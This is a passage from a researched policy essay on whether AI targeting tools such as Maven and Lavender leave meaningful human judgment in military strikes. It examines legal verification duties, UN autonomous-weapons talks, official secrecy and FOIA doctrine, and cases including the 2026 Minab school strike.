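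In practice, the difference matters less than the meaning of "feasible", which many states define as what is practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A planner who lists the warehouse three weeks before a war can order a new photograph, compare it with older ones and look up who owns the building. An officer watching a launcher that may drive off in five minutes can do much less. The duty varies with the situation, as the US government wants any standard to do, but it still requires the officer to use the time and information she has.

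Better software should increase how much checking the law requires. Once an army has a tool that compares ten years of images in seconds, it can hardly claim that the comparison wasn't feasible. But faster targeting can also be an excuse for checking less. If commanders decide to hit a thousand targets on the first day, their staff may truthfully say they had no time for a second look, but the commanders caused that lack of time. The commanders could answer that surprise was a military necessity, which the law allows them to weigh. That probably wouldn't excuse skipping a quick check on a building that wasn't going to move.

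Verifying a recommendation requires evidence that the system didn't use to produce it. If Maven returns the warehouse because the database lists it as a missile store, checking the database again adds nothing. A second model that examined fresh images could reasonably count as part of the verification, provided that staff knew how often it was wrong. An investigator judging whether staff met the duty to verify would want to know which sources they consulted, how old those sources were, and what else they could have checked in the time they had.

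### The Red Cross on decision support

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. For decision-support tools, it has instead recommended limits on design and use. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), it argued that armies should use such tools to inform decisions at "human speed", not to accelerate decisions beyond human intervention. In its 2025 submission to the UN, it accepted that the tools can help people make better-informed decisions, as long as people still do the legal assessment.

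Following this advice would mean giving officers enough time to question a recommendation and information independent of the system to test it against. A second map layer built from the same detections wouldn't be independent.

The ICRC is clearer about machines that attack on their own than about people who follow a machine's suggestion. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to open fire?"), the ICRC holds that an operator who uses AI assistance, for example in navigation, still makes the decision if they choose the target and order the attack. This case is easy because navigation software doesn't influence the choice of target. When software puts one target at the top of a list, it's much less clear how much of the choice is the operator's.

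### What the Geneva decision covers

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 on a text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, Al Bayan reports, but the parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

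The experts can build on earlier work. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a draft that combined prohibitions and regulations and emphasised the human role in the use of force. The conference did not agree to prohibit any type of weapon.

The decision covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Remotely operated drones may fall outside this category because a person can make all the decisions about targeting and force (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Maven and Lavender also fall outside it as long as a person approves each target. Even the strictest treaty the states could agree on in 2028 would not prohibit an officer from approving a machine's target after 20 seconds.

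The talks could affect decision support indirectly, through how the text defines human selection of a target. If any approval counts, an army could avoid the rules by adding an approval button to a system that would otherwise count as autonomous. If the person must also have information and time, the rules might cover some arrangements that armies now describe as decision support.

### Whether authorisation is enough

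American officials argue that the chain of command already provides control, because a commander with training, legal authority and access to a lawyer approves the strike and answers for it. According to the Lieber Institute article, US delegates in Geneva repeatedly argue that the law of war already requires human judgment in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also argue that fixed tests would slow American forces against enemies who ignore such tests, and that too much attention to technical control over a machine can distract from the rule that people are responsible.

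In the article's example, a sailor on a destroyer in the Red Sea has launched a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel. The software identifies and tracks the vessel, but he must use his judgment before authorising the attack. A rigid rule could force him to do everything by hand while other boats approached, and the delay could kill people on his own ship. A mandatory pause could also kill civilians if it let a missile launcher escape and fire at a city.

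Witnesses at the September hearing disagreed. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, expressly included decision-support systems. Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

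Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI compresses the kill chain, it becomes difficult to determine whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike. This is a problem for the Pentagon's defenders too, because a commander who did think carefully would struggle to prove it. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes beyond better checks, calling on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain.

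Joseph Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with the software. He urged lawmakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions suit decision-support systems well, since a system that never fires a weapon can still fail unexpectedly. Chapa also called for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. Training would help them judge how much to trust a recommendation, but it wouldn't give them more time to check it.

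The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good example of how a soldier's judgment can catch what a rule about hostile gunfire would miss. But it is less relevant to a commander approving a list of buildings, who would not have seen anyone's face even before the military had AI.

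The testimony was expert opinion, not measurement, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* describes the whole debate about control as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". The experiments on automation bias give the critics some support, though not all of them found that soldiers defer to machines. The critics' best support may come from the Lieber Institute article, which sets out the US case but also accepts the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza and warns that "appropriate" judgment can erode into nominal oversight when targets arrive in such volume. It recommends minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest.

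A fixed minimum time is the simplest such rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The exemption addresses much of the concern about the Red Sea. But the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names would have easily met this requirement. A few seconds may be enough to stop a weapon that is obviously heading for the wrong vehicle, but not to find out whether a warehouse has changed hands.

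A useful minimum review time for fixed targets would have to be much longer. If the rule required 30 minutes of review per building, 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours. Fifty reviewers could finish in ten hours each, but one commander reviewing every file herself would need more than twelve 40-hour weeks. For targets that planners list weeks before a war, the rule is therefore practical only if the person who signs can delegate reviews to staff. An army that delegated them would have to accept that most of the judgment happens below the commander, and give those reviewers the power to stop a strike.

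The argument that fixed tests lead to deaths is strong when a missile is in the air or a launcher is about to disappear, but much weaker when the target is a building on a list. An army can take longer to decide on buildings without slowing its air defences, and a rule could easily distinguish between the two.

Longer reviews are of little use unless the reviewer can refuse a target. Suppose a reviewer has half an hour, finds that the warehouse file is out of date and wants to take the warehouse off the target list, but her superior needs a hundred more targets by evening and asks her to prove that the building is civilian. Her superior has shifted the burden of proof onto her, although under the presumption in the Pentagon's manual, the people who want the strike should have to show that the building is military.

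### What can be checked without the recommendation

When officials won't disclose what a system recommended, outsiders can still check some of these standards.

| Standard | What an investigator can check without the recommendation | What she would need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by a commander | Who approved the strike, and with what authority | Nothing |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2023 directive) | The weapon's tests and legal reviews | Nothing, since targeting software appears to fall outside the directive |
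| Duty to verify the target | Which feasible checks staff failed to make | Whether staff reasonably relied on the software |
| Tracking | Whether the process missed a fact that should have stopped the strike | Whether the software or the people missed it |
| Tracing | What training and error rates the commander received | Which system she needed to understand |
| Red Cross advice on decision support | How much time reviewers had | Whether their other sources were independent of the system |
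| Article 36's demand for a reason | Very little | Whether the officer knew why the target was on her list |

American officials most often cite standards that an investigator can check without seeing the system's recommendation, but a person who carelessly approved a machine's target would also meet those standards.

The duty to verify is more demanding, and an investigator can sometimes prove a breach without learning anything about the software. If current photographs showed food lorries at the warehouse and nobody looked at the photographs for three weeks, the staff failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether a person or the software proposed it. A wrong target alone doesn't prove a breach, because staff can make every feasible check and still be mistaken.

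Showing that staff met the duty is harder, because if they relied on Maven, an investigator would also need to see its output. Tracking is also easier to disprove than to prove, because one wrongly struck building can show that the process failed to account for an important fact, while a correct strike may just have been lucky.

Mysyshyn's conditions also differ in what an investigator must know to check them. An investigator can estimate the time for review from the number of targets and reviewers, and can learn from orders and other officers whether anyone could refuse a target without penalty. But to judge whether an officer had enough information, the investigator has to know what the system showed the officer and what it left out. An army that wants outsiders to believe its officers understood what they approved therefore has to let someone independent see the recommendation.

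## How and why officials decline to say

Outsiders almost never see what a targeting system recommended, so journalists, lawmakers and bereaved families have to ask officials. Officials have rarely given a clear answer, and in one Iraqi case they gave two replies that are hard to reconcile.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American troops in Jordan. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had stepped outside after hearing the noise and was standing a few metres from the car.

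Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets. Her statement was apparently the military's first in public about AI in individual strikes, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

The military acknowledged the death in stages. In late 2024 it concluded that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In January 2025 an Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence that didn't explain what had happened. A Pentagon report that July confirmed the death of one man.

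In 2026 Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error. Central Command replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

Both statements could be literally true. There would be no indication of AI whether investigators had searched the file and found none or nobody had looked. The second statement makes it more likely that nobody had looked, because a command that had ruled out AI would not have needed to check whether the strike was among Moore's 85.

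The second statement is also odd on its own. Central Command had counted the targets, so somebody must have had a list, and the military knew enough about this missile to write to the dead man's brother. Checking the strike against the list should have been easy. Perhaps the list didn't show which targets Maven had helped to find. The spokesperson, who answered for the task force fighting the Islamic State, may not have had access to it. Or Moore may have exaggerated, and nobody ever had a separate list of AI-assisted strikes.

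Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implied the military was "not keeping a record" of its targeting assessments. She may be right, but one spokesperson's answer is weak evidence of what the military's classified records contain.

The case also does not show that software caused the death of Al-Rawi, who was a bystander. If the car was a lawful target, Maven may have identified it correctly, and the mistake may have been in the estimate of who was near it. Central Command said it had found no errors in that estimate or in the analysts' vetting, so the death has no official explanation.

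### What outsiders can infer from a reply

A press officer who declines to comment, or who refers a reporter to another office as the Pentagon did when Futurism asked about Minab, reveals almost nothing about what the system recommended. She may be hiding a recommendation, know nothing about it, or lack permission to discuss any strike.

An official may also decline to answer because she dislikes the reporter. In November 2026 The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued the Pentagon for records of an alleged list of journalists whom Central Command's staff were to ignore. According to the complaint, as reported in TheWrap's *Journalism Groups Sue Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon Over Alleged ‘Media Blacklist’*, a public affairs official confirmed to the reporter Nick Turse in July that the list existed. Central Command denies keeping such a list and accuses Turse of harassing its staff.

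"Under investigation" is a better reason for not answering, and it implies that an answer will follow. Outsiders can test it by asking again when the investigation ends. In al-Rawi's case, the military had finished its investigation and still couldn't say. This may be common, because the hundreds of civilian harm assessments that Airwars reviewed did not cover the technology used to choose targets. If an official tells a reporter to wait for such an assessment, it may not answer her question.

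Officials also give general assurances, which sound more like answers than a refusal to say does. In a video on 11 March 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He promised that humans would always make the final decisions. Lyngaas reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

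An outsider can infer from these statements that the military uses AI in targeting and that its leaders deny letting software launch attacks on its own. The denial is useful because evidence of a strike without human approval would now contradict what Hegseth told Congress. But neither statement addresses whether software proposed a particular target.

"We cannot tell" is the most revealing reply, if it is true. A command that doesn't know which strikes involved AI can still know that a person approved each one. But it can't know how often its officers accept the software's recommendations, or whether strikes involving AI kill more civilians than others. Any assurance it gives about how officers handle the recommendations would have to be based on its rules, because it couldn't check what happened in the strikes.

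Some commentators treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* (2026) argues that the refusal to say whether Maven was involved in the Minab strike "pretty much tells you right there that it was", because officials would otherwise deny it. This reasoning has some force, but how much depends on how often officials deny involvement when they can truthfully do so.

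Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a system proposed a certain target, and that officials always decline to answer when it did. If they also always decline when it didn't, their silence is no evidence at all, and she should stay at 50%. If they would deny it in 40% of the cases where no system was involved, they would decline in the other 60%, and after hearing them decline she should think:

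probability of a recommendation = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

Officials' silence has raised her estimate from 50% to about 63%. For silence to raise it to 95%, officials would have to issue a denial in about 95% of the cases where they truthfully could. Central Command's first reply about al-Rawi shows that it sometimes denies using AI, so its silence elsewhere may be weak evidence of AI use. Its second reply shows why a denial may also be weak evidence that it didn't use AI.

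How often the military uses Maven is better evidence of its role in a strike than what a spokesperson says. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters, the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, Maven probably had some part in any given strike there. But "supported" might mean only that the target appeared on Maven's map, which is less than a recommendation.

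### The van at Barisha

Officials don't have to decline to answer a question that nobody knows to ask. Days after the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, explained why US forces had attacked a van nearby. He said it had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed" (NPR, 2023). Barakat, the only survivor, said he and his two friends didn't know American troops were there.

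McKenzie's account covered why the troops fired but not how they noticed the van. Project Maven had detected it after human observers missed it. If this had been public in 2019, reporters could have asked what the alert displayed and whether it led the people who saw it to expect an enemy.

NPR reported Barakat's claims that year. The Pentagon reviewed and rejected them, and NPR sued for a copy of the confidential review. NPR reporter Daniel Estrin described flaws in the Pentagon's conclusions, but Maven's role did not become public until 2026.

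The US military began using Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, and Shabibi reports that the number of strikes it aided there is still classified. An official account that doesn't mention AI is therefore poor evidence that the military didn't use any, particularly for strikes before 2024, when few people outside the program would have thought to ask.

### When disclosure helped the government

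The Pentagon has been much more open about AI when discussing successes. According to Klare, senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. CSIS found that the government and its contractors were sharing more about the platform than ever before, including in videos.

One disclosure came in a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued Elon Musk's company xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Mississippi without permits. The turbines power the data centres behind Grok, xAI's language model. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit, and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

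According to the declaration quoted in the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Grok, working through Maven, had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Stanley said this showed the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok had made possible.

Stanley was under oath, so his numbers deserve some weight, but he didn't explain how operators used Grok, according to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He wrote that Grok supported missions within Maven that included "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Spill quotes him as crediting "MSS workflows" (Maven Smart System) with enabling the strikes, and Just Security describes Grok as contributing to those workflows. Grok might have ranked all 2,000 targets or only summarised reports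 about some of them. The government also had a strong reason to make Grok sound important, because it was arguing that a threat to xAI's power supply was a threat to national security.

The dates are uncertain too. Military Times places the 96 hours at the start of the war, but Spill notes that Stanley gave no dates, so his declaration doesn't show whether the period included the Minab strike on 28 February. Two thousand targets in four days, or 500 a day, would fit the opening of the war but could also fit a later stretch. Grok may also not have been the only language model involved. In March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude in the war, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report published by Space War.

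The government's lawyers argued that they had an absolute right to dismiss the lawsuit and that the judge had no role in reviewing their reasons. By that argument, the motion didn't depend on what Stanley had said about strikes in Iran, which makes the disclosure more remarkable. Yet when reporters asked whether Claude had been used in specific attacks, including the one on the school, military officials declined to say, according to IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran*.

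Officials have volunteered AI's role in operations they were proud of and become vague when someone asked about a death, so anyone who counts only confirmed uses of AI will find mostly successes. A defender of the Pentagon could fairly argue that a total for 2,000 unnamed targets reveals less to Iran than a yes or no about one building. But Moore had already been more specific in 2024, when discussing the strikes of a single night.

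### What American law lets officials withhold

A spokesperson has no legal duty to answer a reporter, but the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. Two of the Act's nine exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, such as the one on intelligence sources and methods.

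Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information about military plans, weapons and operations if they can identify how disclosure might damage national security, but forbids them to do so to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. A requester who suspects such a motive will find it hard to prove, because judges usually defer to an agency's explanation of the risk.

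When an agency withholds records in a lawsuit, it normally has to give the court a Vaughn index, a list that describes each record and the reason for keeping it secret. For an AI recommendation, the list alone could reveal whether the system made one. Suppose someone requests every Maven recommendation for the harbour warehouse in the earlier example, and the Pentagon lists one document that it won't release. The requester can't read it, but she has learned that Maven recommended the building.

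An agency can avoid this with a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a record exists. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Jenkins's *The Glomar Hustle* says that about 300 agencies reported giving more than 5,000 such responses between 2017 and 2021.

An agency that gives a Glomar response refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. Outsiders can infer nothing about the facts from this response if the agency gives it whether or not the record exists. But if Central Command denied using AI whenever it truthfully could and gave a Glomar response the rest of the time, every Glomar response would reveal that it had used AI.

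Courts reject an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it has records when the government has already acknowledged what the agency claims to be hiding. In the leading case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on drone strikes, including their legal basis, targets and civilian casualties. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the CIA argued that confirming it had such records would reveal that it was involved or interested in drone strikes, and that denying it would reveal that it was not. A district judge agreed with the CIA in 2011.

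The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in 2013. President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser John Brennan and the former CIA director Leon Panetta had all spoken publicly about US drone strikes. In a passage quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judges wrote that, given those statements, it was "neither logical nor plausible" to claim that the CIA would reveal anything new by admitting an interest in the strikes.

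The court reasoned that the CIA could admit to having documents about drone strikes without revealing whether it operated drones itself, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The ACLU's victory was narrow, because the court sent the case back for the agency to describe the kinds of documents it had but didn't order it to release any, according to the Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA*. By August the U.S. government (2013) was defending a "no number, no list" response, which admits that some records exist but withholds how many there are and what they contain.

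News reports usually don't count as acknowledgment. In a similar case that EPIC, a privacy group, brought against the National Security Agency, judges upheld a Glomar response despite widespread reports of a partnership between the agency and Google, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013). Later rulings collected by Syfert require the person suing to point to specific public information that appears to match what the agency is withholding.

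These rules would make it hard to get an official answer about a particular strike. When anonymous officials tell Bloomberg what Maven recommended, that probably doesn't count as official acknowledgment in the legal sense. Stanley's declaration is official, so the Pentagon could hardly refuse now to confirm that it has records of Maven's use in Iran. But he didn't identify the targets, so his statement doesn't match a request about a particular target.

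Al-Rawi's family would have a better argument, because Moore spoke publicly about the strikes on the night Al-Rawi died. The Pentagon could reply that it doesn't know whether the strike that killed him was one of them. That reply could help the government in court, even though it made Central Command look careless in the press.

In other lawsuits the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court and sometimes ends the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment, and sought the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed nothing important about the secret equipment.

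Other ways of getting the information are also limited. FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* reported in 2024 that federal rules required civilian agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI but exempted the Defense Department. More recently, the Freedom of the Press Foundation accused the Pentagon of trying to shield large amounts of unclassified material from information requests.

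### Israel and Britain

The Israeli military has been more willing than the American military to discuss its systems, mainly to dispute what journalists say about them. It acknowledged in 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and in 2024 it described Lavender as a database that analysts consult. Outsiders can compare that description with the intelligence officers' accounts, but they have learned no more about individual deaths than they have from the Americans. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially accepted that it killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

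Britain has written its version of the Glomar response into law. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body normally has to say whether it holds the information someone requests, but this duty doesn't apply if the answer itself would be likely to harm defence. The Ministry of Defence must also weigh the public interest in answering, a test that the American exemption for classified records lacks. A British requester could argue that a civilian's death justifies an answer. No British case seems to have tested this argument on an AI recommendation.

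### How good the reasons for secrecy are

The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy could learn how to hide from the software. Suppose the Pentagon disclosed, for each of 200 destroyed Iranian launchers, whether Maven had flagged it. If Maven had flagged nine in ten of those under camouflage netting but only one in ten of those under trees, Iran would know to park its remaining launchers under trees.

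An answer about a single building is much less useful to an enemy. Iran already knows that the United States found the warehouse, because a missile hit it. Learning that Maven had ranked it wouldn't help Iran hide other warehouses, since buildings don't move and their addresses are on maps. The argument for secrecy is stronger for the van at Barisha. In 2019, an enemy who learned that software had spotted a vehicle that people had missed would have known that the Americans were watching more than the compound. Seven years later, after a book has described the detection, that reason mostly no longer applies.

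Officials could still worry that each answer makes the next refusal more suspicious. This reasoning underlies the Glomar response and would justify never answering. But the Pentagon has volunteered that AI played a role in one night's strikes and denied that it played a role in one death, so answering selectively has already made its refusals somewhat more suspicious.

Protecting intelligence sources is a weaker reason for refusing to say whether a system proposed a target. If Maven flagged a building because of an intercepted phone call, the military has to protect the call and perhaps its ability to intercept it. But it can say that a system proposed the building without saying what the system relied on. There may be rare exceptions, such as a program so secret that admitting any use of it would expose it, but Maven is not one of them, since the Pentagon demonstrates it at conferences.

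Fairness to the people under investigation is a good reason to wait. If a spokesperson announced that software had recommended a target, some listeners would excuse the officer who approved it and others would assume she had approved it without thinking, before she could explain what she checked. Early answers can also be wrong. But the argument for waiting weakens once investigators have finished, and it never applied to a case like al-Rawi's, in which the command said its investigation was complete and had found no errors.

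A plain yes or no can also mislead, because several outputs from the same system may affect one target. Officials could avoid this in a sentence or two, for example by saying that an analyst had listed the warehouse twelve years earlier and that Maven had ranked it near the top for this operation. Iran would learn nothing from this about American sensors or informants. Revealing that the military had relied on a twelve-year-old entry would be embarrassing, but the 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment.

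## The Minab school strike: how the question was answered

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, workers fenced the building off from the base, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

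In February 2026, the target data that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied to Central Command still labelled the school building as part of the base. A web search could have revealed the error. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes dozens of photos of the pupils on the school's website and an entry in a local business listing. The school belonged to a network affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, which may be why it was next to a base.

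### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds, officials told Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published. It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week.

Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. The school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. This suggests that American planners had picked out the school building along with the rest of the base, and that the missiles had not strayed from another target.

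Death counts differ. Reuters quoted an Iranian ambassador and the Iranian Red Crescent, and CNN quoted state media in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, Airwars describes how it recorded victims' names and ages.

| Source of the count | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 | not given |
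| Iranian Red Crescent | not given | 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 182 |
| Bloomberg, June | about 120 | nearly 200 |
| Bloomberg, September | at least 123 | more than 150 |
| Airwars | more than 100 | not given |

More than 100 children died, and the total death toll was probably between 150 and 200. In July there was still no complete list of the dead, but the scale of the killing isn't in doubt. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some of the names on victim lists with names and ages on body bags and caskets. Iran's government had a stake in the death toll, and its politicisation of the attack made independent reporting harder, according to the Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

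### What officials answered in March

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials later told Bloomberg. The public first heard it from unnamed sources. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation pointed to US forces, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 9 March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. Neither Iran nor Israel has any, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

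On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings in more detail. According to those findings, the strike was a targeting mistake, and officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the DIA. When NPR asked for comment that day, the Pentagon didn't respond, and White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that the investigation was ongoing and that the United States "does not target civilians". That denial concerned intent, and would be true even if every officer involved had carelessly believed that the school was a naval building.

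The Pentagon also declined to discuss with Reuters the school's website, the satellite images or the decision to target the compound. Because officials were refusing to say anything about how the site became a target, their refusal to answer questions about AI from Futurism and The Washington Post is very weak evidence that they had something to hide about software in particular.

On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA.

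Members of Congress tried to get the answer sooner. More than 120 House Democrats asked directly about AI in their letter of 12 March. On 13 July more than two dozen senators gave the Pentagon a week to finish its investigation and hand it over complete and unredacted, with an unclassified version for the public. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they also noted that investigators had reportedly submitted their work in April. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing and that there were no updates.

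On 24 July a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked Hegseth about the school's place on the lists of targets that the military had selected before the war. This change of subject was useful because an answer would have to cover both the old record and whatever software did with it.

### Semafor's sources blame humans

On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. His sources pointed to the missed changes in satellite images and to public information about the school that analysts had overlooked or failed to enter in the database.

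Later reporting supported much of this, but many of the details came from people explaining how the military normally works. They said the compound "would have been" a deliberate target and was "likely" on a list that Central Command had maintained for years. These sources can explain where such an error usually starts, but they can say much less about what Maven did with this site in February.

He also argued that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. That is probably true of software told to search for schools. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for even the standard computer-vision comparison of old and new images. An AI tool that could have caught the mistake protects people only if somebody uses it, and it may do harm if people believe it is running when it isn't.

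In the same article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, warned of people "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs" and cutting short human review.

### The analyst's note

In June Bloomberg found out how the correct information had been lost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst looking at possible future targets in Iran noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders.

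Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, and none of them updated the database. A link between the two systems would have carried the 2019 note across, but its absence is only part of the explanation, because the later reviewers also had a chance to notice the school and correct the entry.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Bloomberg's findings on the Modernized Integrated Database. Engineers built the database in the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

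The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the new walls and entrances had been up for two years, and a 2018 satellite image already showed the painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The imagery's age therefore doesn't fully explain the mistake, since a 2019 picture should have shown much the same school. More likely, nobody examined it closely, or someone who did had already accepted the label.

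It isn't public whether the tool holding the analyst's note was among the 150 or more sources that Maven combines. If it was, the software had access to the warning, but nobody had designed it to connect the note with the target. If it wasn't, an officer using Maven could have believed she was seeing everything the military knew about the site when the most important note was in a tool Maven didn't draw on.

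Target vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target, should have been another chance to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting was a neglected career and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for it.

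### The July reports: bypassed warnings and a missing review

On 7 July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, as Common Dreams recounted. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders bypassed them for "expediency", and the sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

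The excerpted accounts of CNN's report describe warnings about the age of the intelligence and don't suggest that any alert identified a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, a commander in a hurry may have treated it as routine. That would be a poor excuse, because the check the warnings called for could have revealed the playground.

Nine days later, in a second CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen wrote that the military assesses a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic matters, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. Staff finished these within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish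 what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said the Pentagon was "in damage control". They pointed to the year before, when a third-stage DIA assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director lost his job after the assessment became public.

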